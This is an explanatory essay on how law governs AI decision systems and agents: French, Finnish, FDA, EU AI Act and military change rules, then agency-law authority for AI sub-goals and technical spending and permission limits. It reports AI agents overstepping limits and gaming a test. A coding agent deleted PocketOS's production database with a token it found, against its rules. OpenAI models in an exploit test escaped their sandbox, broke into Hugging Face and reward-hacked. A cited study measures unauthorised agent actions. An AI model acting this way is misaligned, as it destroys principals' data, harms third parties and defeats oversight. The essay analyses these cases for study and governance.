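The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the experiment. The software could flag only types of event that a government decree had listed, and no individual decision or prosecution could rest on its output alone. Where a system used machine learning, people had to be able to check that its criteria were objective and to correct bias or misuse. The court was satisfied that the software's development, use and possible changes would always remain under human control.

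A system could therefore learn to recognise abandoned parcels more reliably, but it could not start flagging people who loiter near exits unless the decree listed loitering. The Conseil constitutionnel's official commentary (2023) restates the 2018 prohibition, and its case file (2023) reprints the original paragraphs, but neither explains what counts as revising a rule.

### Finland: people write the rules

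Finnish law is stricter because it also restricts who can write the rules. Since May 2023, Finland's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities decide matters automatically under processing rules drawn up in advance. A companion statute on information management defines these as rules written by a natural person. The authority approves the automated procedure in a formal decision before using it.

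The authority must also consider beforehand whether a type of case needs individual judgement. If it does, an official must assess the aspects that need it before software can complete the decision. A person who gets an unfavourable automated decision must generally be able to ask for a free reconsideration, which the authority must not automate.

The French and Finnish rules differ most clearly when software derives a rule and an official approves it. In France, the official's validation may be enough to comply. In Finland, an official who picks an income threshold from a statistical analysis and writes it into the rules has probably complied, since a person wrote the rule. An official who approves a neural network with billions of numerical settings has not written a comparable rule.

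This strictness may rule out useful patterns that a trained model could find but no official could put into words. That matters little where a statute already fixes what a person is owed, as with a child allowance, because there is nothing to predict, but it matters more where a decision depends on a forecast, such as which jobseekers would benefit from a training course.

### Approving changes before they happen

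Refusing to allow changes to medical software can itself be dangerous. A program that detects strokes on brain scans may become less accurate when hospitals buy new scanners. If the manufacturer needed new approval each time it retrained the program, hospitals might have to use the less accurate version on patients for months.

A 2022 US statute lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. Under the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the method for developing and testing each one, and the risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the method and the device keeps its intended use. The guidance covers changes that the software makes automatically as well as updates that the manufacturer installs. A change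 outside the plan needs a new application if it is significant enough that it would have needed one without a plan. A change to the plan itself usually needs a new application too.

Suppose the plan for the stroke program allows retraining on images from new scanners if the new version still detects more than 90 percent of strokes. The manufacturer has to show this with 95 percent confidence. If the program finds a share *p* of the strokes in a test set that contains *n* of them, the lower end of the usual confidence interval is approximately

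*p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A version that finds 465 of 500 strokes has a detection rate of 93 percent and passes because its lower bound is about 90.8 percent, while one that finds 93 of 100 has the same rate but fails because its lower bound is 88 percent. The plan therefore has to specify the test size as well as the target.

The plan also has to specify what each version is compared with. If it let each update be one percentage point worse than the version before, ten updates could take the detection rate from 93 percent to 83 percent without violating the plan. A fixed minimum, or a comparison with the version that the FDA originally reviewed, prevents this.

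The FDA's approach works because doctors can establish whether a patient had a stroke, whereas there is no comparable way to establish whether a fee waiver decision was correct. A hospital could promise that its agent will continue to match officials' decisions in 95 percent of cases, but the agent could meet that target while refusing everyone with one uncommon kind of hardship.

### The EU version, and when it applies

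The EU's AI Act uses the same idea for "high-risk" systems. Its high-risk list covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, so it would probably cover an agent that decides on fee waivers. Before such a system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

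Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Broadly, a modification is substantial if the original assessment did not plan for it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

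This resembles the American plan, which the FDA approves before the system is in use, but for most of the listed uses, including public benefits, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A company can therefore define the range of permitted changes, judge the range acceptable and later decide whether a change fell within it. Public regulators can investigate and impose penalties, but normally only after the system is in use. If the hospital makes a substantial modification itself, it takes on the provider's duties, including the new assessment.

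None of this binds the hospital's supplier yet. The high-risk duties were to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and toys. Systems already on the market when the duties start are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private company therefore has a reason to launch a system before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterward.

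### Testing again after a change

The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human involvement. Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

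After the initial operational tests, any further change to the system must be tested to make sure it hasn't weakened critical safety features. Testers rerun earlier tests on the new software, a process called regression testing. They also check for new operating states, which are modes such as searching, tracking or returning to base, and for changes in how the weapon moves between them. Each new or revised state gets additional testing as necessary. A modified weapon must go back to the senior officials if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what they approved.

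Under the directive, testers examine the changed weapon itself, so they might catch a side effect that the developers had not foreseen. Unlike an FDA plan, the directive doesn't require anyone to predict which changes will be useful. But testing takes time, and it only works if the system doesn't change between the test and its use. Software that revised its targeting rule during a mission would be running a version that nobody had tested.

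It also helps if engineers can list the weapon's states. They could list the hospital agent's basic operations, such as reading a file or sending an email, but not all the sub-goals it might use them to pursue.

### When the rules are fixed but the sub-goals are not

Most of these laws assume that a system changes when someone alters its code or it learns from new data. An AI agent can behave differently in every case without either happening. Imagine that a public hospital in Lyon uses an AI agent to decide on fee waivers. The waivers depend only on income and housing, so no health data are involved. The vendor has frozen the model, and the hospital has written the criteria, which require that a patient earn less than €25,000 and have lost her home in the past year. The agent decides what to find out for each application. It asks one patient for a bank's repossession notice and checks another's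 old address in a public register. Is this an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies?

The hospital's lawyer could argue that it isn't:

1. The French bar applies to algorithms that can revise the rules by which they decide.
2. Those rules are the criteria for granting or refusing a waiver, and steps taken to establish the facts are something else.
3. The agent's sub-goals only establish facts.
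4. The criteria and the model are the same for the first patient and the nine-hundredth.
5. So the agent does not revise its rules.

The first premise follows the court's wording. The second has some support in the 2023 decision, where the cameras' software could improve at recognising an event but could not add to the list of events. A patient's lawyer might answer that the court based the bar on a duty to explain how the algorithm handled each person's case, and that the explanation must include what the agent investigated. That is a good reason to make the hospital disclose the agent's steps, but it doesn't make every step a rule. An official who phones a landlord also owes the patient an honest account of the call, but the call doesn't change the law.

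The fourth premise may be false even though the model is frozen, because many agents keep notes between tasks. After a forged letter in the fortieth case, the agent might write "do not accept landlords' letters" in its notes and follow this from then on. Patient 41 would then face a stricter rule than patient 39 did, which the hospital hasn't approved. The French bar should cover this agent. Because the bar concerns what an algorithm is capable of, it arguably applies from the start, unless the hospital clears the notes after each case or has an official approve any that carry over.

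The patient's lawyer has a stronger argument if the hospital wrote only "special circumstances" and left the agent to decide what counts as special. The lawyer could say that the agent is really applying a rule it constructs each time, and that this rule keeps changing without anyone validating it.

This stretches the word "revise" too far, because the hospital never supplied a rule definite enough to be revised. But the hospital's use of the agent would fall outside what the court approved, whether or not the agent counts as self-revising. The court upheld the 2018 law because controllers would define the rules and criteria in advance, and this hospital has left that work to the agent.

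### When a choice of evidence becomes a rule

The remaining premise, the third, is that the sub-goals only establish facts. Let *x* be a patient's actual situation, *g* the agent's way of choosing which evidence to collect, and *f* the hospital's written rule. The agent's decision is *f*(*g*(*x*)), because it applies the rule only to the evidence it has collected. If *g* changes, the decision can change even when the hospital keeps *f* fixed.

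Suppose 100 patients meet both criteria and mention that they have lost their homes, but none encloses proof. The agent asks 60 for proof, receives it and waives their fees. It refuses the other 40 without asking for proof. All 100 were entitled to a waiver under the written rule.

These cases had the same facts but different outcomes, so the agent seems to have changed the decision rule. But if an official had forgotten to write to 40 patients, we would say the official had investigated badly, and a court could set those refusals aside without finding that anyone had made a new rule.

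Whether the agent changed the hospital's rule depends on why it didn't ask the 40 patients for proof. If it skipped them at random, it applied the rule carelessly. But if it skipped them because they owed less than €500 and it had adopted the sub-goal of concentrating on large debts, it applied its own criterion that patients with small debts must send proof without being asked. The agent has changed the rule if its practice can be stated as a condition that patients have to meet and that condition isn't in the written criteria.

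An agent can change a rule in a single case. If the criteria accept any reliable proof of a lost home and a patient has a court order, the agent is still fact-finding when it asks for the bank's notice as well. But it adds a requirement if it refuses her because she can't produce the notice.

The hospital can measure how often the choice of evidence affects the result by having the agent process the same files twice, starting from scratch each time, with a set of documents it can request. If 12 of 200 files come out differently, the outcome for roughly 6 percent of patients, or about 54 in 900 applications, depends on which documents the agent requests. The hospital would then have to read the 12 files to find out whether the cause was chance or an unwritten condition. The test would miss any condition that the agent applied both times.

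The other laws treat this agent differently. A Finnish authority would probably have to write down when the software must request proof, because an official must make any choice that needs case-by-case judgement. Under the AI Act, a new sub-goal probably doesn't count as a modification, since the system is doing what it did when the provider assessed it. The provider would have to account for varying results during the original assessment, under the requirements on accuracy and oversight.

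A French hospital might try to avoid the bar by having an official sign the 40 refusals, so that the algorithm is no longer their sole basis. But the official would see only the evidence the agent chose to collect. *Algorithmes, systèmes d’IA et services publics* raises the question of what happens if one fully automated step plays a determining role in a multi-step decision. If French courts treated the agent's choice of evidence as the EU's Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's credit scores, the official's signature would not be enough, and the hospital would need to control and validate how the agent decides which patients to ask.

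## Which sub-goals fall within the authority given

A French hospital has to define its agent's rules in advance, but a private clinic can give its agent a one-sentence instruction and leave the rest open. The clinic's sentence about gloves and syringes doesn't mention accounts, contract terms or passwords. Agency law has long filled such gaps with implied authority, which is authority to do what is necessary or incidental to the task even though nobody mentioned it.

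An AI agent probably isn't a legal agent, so a court would apply these rules to it only by analogy. But the clinic still has to establish what the sentence covered if it makes a claim against its vendor or if its owners blame the purchasing manager for letting the software sign a contract.

### How agency law reads a short instruction

Under section 2.02 of the third Restatement, a legal agent may do what the principal has designated or implied, and "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The scope of this authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's words and objectives when deciding how to act. An agent who knows what the principal meant by a phrase must follow that meaning. Otherwise, the agent must read the instruction in context, as a reasonable person in the same position would.

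According to Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a law-school text, someone told to drive a package across the country may buy fuel on the principal's behalf. Similarly, someone asked to repair brakes could order the parts but couldn't open a laboratory to develop better brakes.

The Restatement's commentary assumes that a person who wants something done also wants the necessary steps taken in the usual way. A US appeals court cited this passage in *Dye v. Tamko* (2018), summarised in the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018). Homeowners had hired roofers, who ordered and opened packages of shingles with the maker's terms printed on the wrapping. The court held that these terms, including a clause sending disputes to arbitration, bound the homeowners because the roofers' authority to buy shingles included authority to accept the terms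 of sale.

Open Casebook describes another 2018 case, in which a court found that a lawyer who handled a client's tax and estate planning had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form. Going into hospital isn't part of planning an estate, whereas the roofers had accepted terms attached to the thing they were hired to buy.

Implied authority can also come from custom or from a person's position, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, so a purchasing manager generally has authority to do what purchasing managers usually do. In a few emergencies, the law also lets one person act for another without consent, as when a carrier sells fruit that is about to rot. This is called "agency of necessity". The clinic's software could hardly rely on it with nine days of gloves left, because there was plenty of time to ask the manager.

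### A parcel with a $100 limit

Riedl and Desai illustrate implied authority with a principal who wants a document sent by overnight mail, delivered by 10 a.m., for up to $100. UPS charges $95 and the US Postal Service charges $75. An agent who chooses UPS despite the higher price has probably acted within their authority, because the price is under the limit and the postal service has had problems recently. If the agent spends $150, the extra $50 is probably unauthorised and the agent has to pay it.

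Suppose instead that no carrier can deliver by 10 a.m. for less than $100. The principal's deadline and budget now conflict, and the agent may not break either one to meet the other, so it should ask the principal. Software that treats the delivery as its goal and the price as only a preference would wrongly overspend.

The difficulty is greater if the principal sets no price. Riedl and Desai cite a real AI shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. An instruction to buy eggs might imply "at the best price available", but during a bird-flu outbreak that price may be very high. Most people sent to buy eggs would phone before paying that much, or come home without them.

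### Where the test strains for software

Section 2.02 depends on what the agent reasonably understood, and it isn't clear what would count as understanding in software. The clinic's agent might log "annual contract is fine, the manager wants savings", but it would be odd if software could widen its own authority by writing such a line.

The simplest way to adapt the test is to ignore the agent's beliefs and keep the reasonable-person standard. A court would ask what a competent purchasing manager would have understood from the same instruction, stock figures and emails. The software's log would still be useful as evidence against anyone arguing that it acted within its authority. If the log contained the note "manager only wants three months", nobody could plausibly argue that the instruction looked open-ended.

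The court would also have to decide which information to attribute to this imaginary manager. Mona, the agent that ran the Stockholm café, lost track of old orders when they dropped out of its context window. An employee who forgets an email from the boss has still received it, and courts should treat software the same way. Otherwise an agent would gain authority whenever it lost the record of an instruction that limited it.

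The American Law Institute's test applies when the agent acts, so a permission given on the first day of the quarter can cover an aim adopted in the fifth week. The permission is tied to the clinic's objective, and what that objective requires changes with the facts. The agent had no reason to open an account elsewhere while the usual supplier could deliver, but gained a reason to do so when that supplier ran out. New facts can also narrow the agent's authority. If the manager writes in week six that half the clinic is closing for repairs, the agent may no longer place an order that would have been fine in week five.

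Judging each act as of the time it happens also avoids hindsight. An order that looked sensible when the agent placed it is still within the agent's authority even if the new supplier goes bankrupt a month later.

The $50 is harder. A human agent who has to pay for overspending has a reason to check the limit first. Riedl and Desai point out that software faces no such penalty, so the sender loses the $50 unless the vendor has agreed to cover it or the sender's bank card refuses the payment. Charging the sender rather than UPS fits Dalley's view in *A Theory of Agency Law* that people who act through agents shouldn't escape the consequences of that choice. But this only settles who pays the carrier, and the sender may still have a good claim against the vendor, or against an employee who carelessly set up the software without a spending limit.

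### Five questions about a sub-goal

These rules can be turned into a test for any sub-goal an AI agent adopts:

1. Does the agent need it to reach the goal?
2. Is it a usual part of such a task?
3. Did the principal forbid it, or would the principal plainly object?
4. Could the principal lawfully do it in person?
5. Does it use access or money that the principal never gave?

A sub-goal that is either needed or usual is within the agent's authority by default, since section 2.02 covers acts that are necessary *or* incidental. It falls outside that authority if the principal forbade it or would plainly object, if it is unlawful, or if it relies on access or money the principal never gave.

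"Need" has to mean more than "would help", because nearly anything might help. For example, buying a glove factory would save the clinic money on gloves, but the clinic doesn't need to own one.

The question about lawfulness reflects the limits on the principal's own rights. The Restatement requires agents to follow instructions only when they are lawful, and if the law doesn't allow an act to be delegated, an agent's performance of it doesn't count as the principal's. *Delegation Rights* (2026) similarly argues that AI agents working inside a user's online accounts have derivative authority, which can't exceed what the account holder may do.

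The question about access overlaps with the question of what the principal would object to, since most people object when someone uses a password they never handed over. It should still be asked separately, because software can search thousands of files in minutes and try any password it finds. The principal may not know the password is there, and so can't be expected to forbid its use.

### The clinic's sub-goals

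Finding a cheaper supplier for the same gloves is clearly within the agent's authority. The usual supplier is out of stock for three weeks, comparing prices is an ordinary part of purchasing, and the clinic has given no instruction against it. Switching to thinner gloves is probably outside that authority unless the clinic has accepted similar substitutes before. A purchasing manager would normally ask the nurses first, particularly if they handle drugs that can pass through thin material.

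The trade account is incidental to buying from a new supplier, and so are its ordinary terms, as with the roofers' shingles. The agent may accept 30 days to pay and arbitration of disputes about the gloves. But if the terms also let the supplier contact the clinic's patients with offers, a reasonable manager wouldn't think a request for gloves covered them. In an example from Open Casebook, an agent hired to buy books lacks authority to sign a contract that also requires the buyer to arbitrate an unrelated personal grievance against the seller. This suggests that the clinic's agent would have to get the clause removed, find another supplier or ask for permission.

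The one-year contract falls outside the agent's implied authority, which lets it choose how to do what the principal asked but doesn't extend to everything that might be good for the principal. The manager asked for a quarter's supplies within $40,000, and the contract commits the clinic to $144,000 over a year. It falls outside even though purchasing managers do sign annual contracts, the clinic will still need gloves next quarter, and the 10 percent discount saves it $4,000 a quarter.

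A human who signed it wouldn't necessarily owe the clinic the whole $104,000 above the limit, because the clinic gets gloves for the money. The sender in the parcel example got nothing useful for the extra $50. Suppose the supplier agrees to cancel after one quarter for a fee of $9,000. The clinic has already saved $4,000 by then, so its net loss is $5,000.

Whether the agent has authority to get a login to the purchasing portal depends on how it gets one. It may ask the manager, because asking doesn't commit the clinic to anything. Using the colleague's password is outside its authority, since nobody gave it that access and it can buy gloves elsewhere. The agent might have a better case if the purchasing staff openly kept their passwords in the shared file for one another, because custom can create authority. Even then, the clinic couldn't give permission on behalf of the portal's owner,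 so the agent would still be breaking the owner's rules if they allow only the named employee to use the account.

### PocketOS: a deletion nobody asked for

PocketOS makes reservation software for car-rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers relied on. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It adopted the sub-goal of fixing the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

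To do this, the agent used an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete storage. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups as well. That weekend, people arrived to pick up cars from Crane's customers, which had no record of them.

Deleting the volume was not necessary, since the agent could have corrected the credential or asked for help. It is less clear whether deleting it was usual, because developers do sometimes delete test storage and rebuild it. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model generated it afterwards. Even if it is accurate, it does little to show that the deletion was authorized. An honest mistake can fall within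 an agent's authority if it is reasonable, but a reasonable engineer would have checked what was on the volume first.

The agent's standing rules prohibited destructive or irreversible "git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Under section 2.02, this rule also covered deleting the volume, because anyone reading it in context would see that it was meant to prevent irreversible damage. A very literal reading might exclude the deletion, since the agent made it through Railway's systems and not through Git, a tool for tracking versions of code. The agent exceeded its authority because PocketOS would plainly have objected and had never given it the token for this purpose, not because the deletion was unlawful. PocketOS was entitled to delete its own storage.

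Crane blamed Cursor for relying on written rules that its software could ignore. He blamed Railway for deleting a volume without asking for confirmation and for issuing tokens that worked on everything. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that narrower tokens had been available, but conceded that the setup process hadn't made the choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data. Deletions through its API now take effect only after 48 hours.

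### Hugging Face: a break-in to pass a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for solutions to the test.

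OpenAI had restricted the agents' network access to installing software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers whom OpenAI let examine its records, found that the instructions also allowed the agents to complete each task only by using a specified weakness in a specified target. The agents instead adopted the sub-goals of reaching the internet and getting into Hugging Face's systems, partly with credentials that others had left exposed online. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services.

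OpenAI first explained that the models had been "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. In a later technical report, it attributed the behaviour to a combination of causes. The models had learned "reward hacking", which means earning a score in a way the test's designers didn't intend. They also kept working for a very long time and exchanged messages with one another, and some of the tasks appeared to be impossible. OpenAI reported that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

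The impossible tasks show why necessity alone can't give an agent authority. If the permitted method can't work, only forbidden methods might, so breaking into another company can look necessary. But section 2.02 covers what is necessary for the principal's objectives, and OpenAI's objective was to find out whether its models could exploit a particular weakness. A high score was only a way of measuring this, and a stolen answer would have made the measurement worthless, so an agent with an impossible task should have reported that it had failed.

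Hacking was the agents' job, so it was "usual" in a sense, but they were authorised to hack only the assigned targets. OpenAI also couldn't have authorised the break-in at Hugging Face, because it had no right to enter those systems itself.

METR found that agents often noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside what the user had authorised, and mostly carried on. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A human delegate who had written that could not claim to have reasonably believed that Hugging Face was within their authority. Unclear instructions did not cause the break-in, so clearer ones might not have prevented it.

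OpenAI's description of the actions as unintended is convincing on the question of authority, but who should pay for the damage is a separate question. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that the law hasn't settled who is liable when an agent attacks a company that nobody told it to interact with.

### Is a working credential permission?

One could object that computer systems grant permission based on credentials rather than objectives. Abdelwahab explains that the request to delete PocketOS's volume was authenticated with a valid token, and that Railway's system carried it out as it would have for any other program. Automated tools rely on this behavior. Railway's service would be useless if it had to work out what each customer wanted before obeying a valid request. Customers who want to limit a token's permissions can create a narrower one.

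The objection has some support in American hacking law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to obtain that kind of information from the database, even though his purpose was improper.

The objection is right about Railway, because a company that receives a valid request usually can't see the instructions behind it and has good reason to treat it as the customer's. But PocketOS and its software vendor are in a different position, because they can find out what the user asked for. Similarly, the ruling in Van Buren's case cleared him of hacking but didn't mean that his department had authorised him to sell information.

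Actual authority requires the principal to communicate permission, and handing over a credential can do that. If the clinic's manager gives the agent a payment card and tells it to buy gloves, the card is good evidence that the agent may pay for gloves. Crane's token was evidence that whoever he gave it to was allowed to manage web domains. But he didn't give it to the coding agent, and he didn't know the token could be used to delete storage. Abdelwahab acknowledges that nobody told the agent to delete a database.

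In the Hugging Face incident, some of the credentials that the agents used belonged to strangers who had exposed them by accident. If possession of a working credential were permission, as the objection implies when taken literally, anyone who found a leaked password would be authorised to use the account. A defender could limit the claim to credentials that the principal owns, but then permission depends on ownership, which matters because the owner gets to decide who may use the credential and for what.

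Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around the difference between what an agent can do and what it is authorised to do. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, they expanded 44 documented cases of AI agents overstepping into 286 tasks. Each task specified the user's instruction, what would count as finishing, and particular actions that the user hadn't authorised. Those actions remained technically possible, so an agent that could delete a file still had to work out whether it should.

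The study covered four models in 24 configurations, with 6,864 runs in total. The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2 percent of runs, with rates from 10.5 to 26.6 percent depending on the configuration. The rate was almost the same, 19.1 percent, when the agent finished the task. The clinic's manager therefore can't infer from a full glove cupboard that the agent stayed within its authority.

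The researchers based the tasks on known failures and added pressures that might lead an agent to overstep, so these figures don't mean that one in five everyday tasks will go wrong. But they counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others. Surprisingly, in matched versions of the same tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6 percent). The mismatched credential in the PocketOS case was also an ordinary pressure.

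The agents also overstepped at similar rates whether or not the unauthorised action would do direct harm. Harmless overstepping still matters legally. If the clinic's agent signs a one-year contract that turns out to be a bargain, the clinic has lost nothing, but it never agreed to the contract.

### Approving an act afterwards

The clinic might be happy to keep the bargain, and a principal can approve an unauthorised act after it has happened, which is called ratification. *Breach of Warranty of Authority*, a law blog's guide, explains that under the Restatement a principal can ratify by expressly agreeing to be bound or by behaving in a way that justifies the assumption that they agree. The law then treats the act as authorised from the beginning, and a human agent is no longer liable to the other party for having lacked authority.

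Ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts. Suppose the agent sends the manager a summary that reads "changed supplier, saved $4,000" and leaves out the contract's length. If the manager pays the first invoice thinking the clinic has bought gloves for three months, the clinic has not ratified a one-year commitment. If the manager reads the contract and keeps paying, the clinic probably has ratified it. The clinic also has to accept the contract as a whole, so it can't keep the discount and reject the remaining nine months.

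When software makes a contract, ratification may matter little between the clinic and the supplier, because the contract probably already binds the clinic. It matters more between the clinic and its vendor, who might argue that by accepting the gloves, the clinic gave up any complaint about how the software ordered them. Under the Restatement, a principal who ratifies a human agent's act only to avoid a loss can still hold the agent responsible. By analogy, a clinic that keeps the contract because cancelling would cost $9,000 should still be able to claim against the vendor.

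Ratification can't supply somebody else's consent. If the manager learns that the agent has been using the colleague's password and tells it to carry on, the clinic has approved the practice, but the portal's owner hasn't. The manager may also have made the clinic's position worse. The clinic could argue before that no person had intentionally entered the portal, but now the manager knows about each login and wants it to happen.

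A principal who repeatedly accepts an act without objecting can also create authority for the agent to do it again. If the agent buys thinner gloves in spring, and the manager sees the change in the order history and pays without comment, the clinic can still argue that the order was unauthorised. If the same thing happens in summer and autumn, the clinic will struggle to make that argument about the winter order.

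## Limits set before the system starts

If the agent keeps buying thinner gloves, the clinic's manager can restrict what it is able to do. For instance, the purchasing system could reject any order for gloves that the nurses haven't approved. That would be a limit, which holds whatever sub-goal the agent adopts. "Don't buy thinner gloves" is an instruction, which the agent has to interpret. The agent may misread an instruction or lose track of it. It may also understand the instruction and carry on anyway, as many of OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

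PocketOS's rule against destructive commands was only an instruction to the agent. A token restricted to web domains would have set a limit, because Railway's servers would have refused the deletion regardless of what the agent concluded about its task.

An instruction can still support the clinic's claim against the vendor after a loss, but a limit prevents the order that would cause it.

Limits need interpreting too. If the manager wants "medical supplies only" and the bank enforces this by the type of shop, the card will also pay for a sofa from a medical supplier. But a person interprets the limits, before the agent starts. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, says that the people who will answer for the outcome must set the policy the agent operates within. They must decide in advance which acts are reversible, which need review first and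 which nobody may delegate, and they must revisit those decisions as conditions change.

### What a limit can restrict

| Kind of limit | Example for the clinic | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Money | No more than $40,000 in new commitments | The agent wastes $39,000 |
| Time | No orders after the last day of the quarter | An order from the last day arrives a month later |
| Counterparties | Only 12 suppliers that the manager has checked | One of the 12 doubles its prices |
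| Data | Stock counts and price lists, but no patient records | A nurse has typed a patient's name into a stock note |
| Classes of action | Searching and ordering, but not opening accounts | The only supplier with gloves requires an account |
| Irreversible acts | No non-refundable payments | The supplier promises refunds and goes bankrupt |

The wording of a financial limit matters. A cap on what the clinic pays this quarter would allow the one-year glove contract, but a cap on new commitments would block it.

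Irreversible acts are the hardest to define in advance, because whether an act can be undone depends on its surroundings. For example, a company can recover from deleting a database only if a backup survives. If a manager bans "irreversible acts", the agent still has to interpret which acts those are. It is safer to ban specific acts by name, or to make them reversible, as Railway did by delaying deletions.

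### Passing on part of the authority

Suppose the clinic's agent divides the work among three other agents. One buys gloves, one buys syringes, and one places rush orders for either. This is sub-delegation, the passing of some of the authority one has received to another person or system. A legal agent can't give a subagent more authority than the agent has, and designers of computer systems apply the same rule, which they call attenuation.

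If *P* is the set of actions that the clinic permits its agent, and *C* is the set that the agent permits the glove-buyer, attenuation requires

*C* ⊆ *P*.

The glove-buyer, with permissions *C*, may do only what the clinic's agent, with permissions *P*, may do. If the glove-buyer starts another agent with permissions *D*, then *D* ⊆ *C* ⊆ *P*, so even a long chain of agents stays within the clinic's original grant.

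Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, build this rule into an authorisation system for AI agents. In their example, an agent may edit proposals but not budgets. They think it more practical to limit which resources an agent may touch than to list its permitted actions, since an agent can come up with actions nobody anticipated.

Attenuation has to hold for each principal separately. For example, a vendor might run a single rush-order agent for two clinics, the first of which allows 12 suppliers and the second any supplier. If the agent places the first clinic's order through the second clinic's account, it uses a permission it holds, but on behalf of a clinic that never had that permission to give. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the long-standing "confused deputy" problem in computer security.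 To prevent it, the system has to check whose task each action belongs to, as well as whether the agent holds a valid credential.

### Three sub-agents and one budget

The clinic's agent now gives each of its three sub-agents a spending cap of $20,000. Together, they can spend $60,000, which is more than the $40,000 the clinic allowed, even though each cap seems properly attenuated because it is well below that limit.

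Attenuation compares what each sub-agent may do with what its parent may do, one sub-agent at a time. A budget is different because every purchase by one sub-agent should reduce what the others may spend. If the clinic's budget is *B* and the caps are *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃, it isn't enough that each cap is below *B*. With separate caps, the clinic also needs

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃ ≤ *B*.

The agent could satisfy this by allowing each sub-agent $13,333, but fixed shares waste spending authority. If the clinic needs $18,000 of gloves, $6,000 of syringes and $9,000 of rush orders, the total is only $33,000, but the glove-buyer would be $4,667 short while the other two would leave more than $11,000 unspent.

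It is better for all three to draw on one balance. Let *S* be the money already committed, *R* the money reserved for orders in progress and *c* the cost of a new order. The system approves the order only if

*S* + *R* + *c* ≤ *B*.

The individual $20,000 caps can stay alongside this rule so that the glove-buyer can't use up the whole budget in the first week.

A shared balance can still be overspent if two sub-agents check it at the same moment. Suppose $12,000 is left and two sub-agents each want to place an $8,000 order. Each sees enough money for its own order, so both buy, and the clinic overspends by $4,000. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), explains that the standard remedy is to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step. The first sub-agent's reservation then leaves $4,000, so the system refuses the second order.

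If a supplier's website stops responding halfway through an $8,000 order, nobody knows whether the order went through. The system should keep the $8,000 reserved until the supplier confirms either way. The sub-agent may also try again. Conventional software attaches the same reference number to each attempt, so a supplier's system that supports this can recognise a repeat and ignore it. Zhou and Zhang point out that an AI agent might change its plan after the failure, for example by splitting the order in two or trying another supplier. The new orders would not match the original reference number, and the clinic could end up with twice as many gloves as it meant to buy.

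This is a good reason to apply the limit to the result the clinic wants, such as 200 boxes this month, as well as to each order. Every purchase should count towards those 200 boxes, however many times the agent revises its plan.

### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

A sequence of actions can defeat an approval threshold as well as a budget. If orders above $5,000 need the manager's approval, an agent could place four orders of $4,900 and spend $19,600 without asking. It may do this without trying to evade the rule, because it has adopted the sub-goal of avoiding delays and found that smaller orders arrive sooner.

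Privacy limits can fail in a similar way. The agent may read the appointment list to estimate how many gloves the clinic will need, and it may email suppliers. It must not email patients' names to suppliers, but it could do so by combining these two permitted steps.

A more accurate model therefore applies permission to whole sequences of actions. A sequence can be forbidden even when each action in it is permitted on its own, so a system that enforces these limits has to remember what has already happened. Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes such a system. According to Zhou and Zhang, it records each session's history, scope and budgets and rejects forbidden combinations. Its guarantee assumes that somebody has specified adequate restrictions and that the system decides on requests one at a time.

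Specifying these limits is a lot of work. Even ignoring the order of the steps, an agent with 40 tools has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible sets of three, and nobody at the clinic is going to review these combinations.

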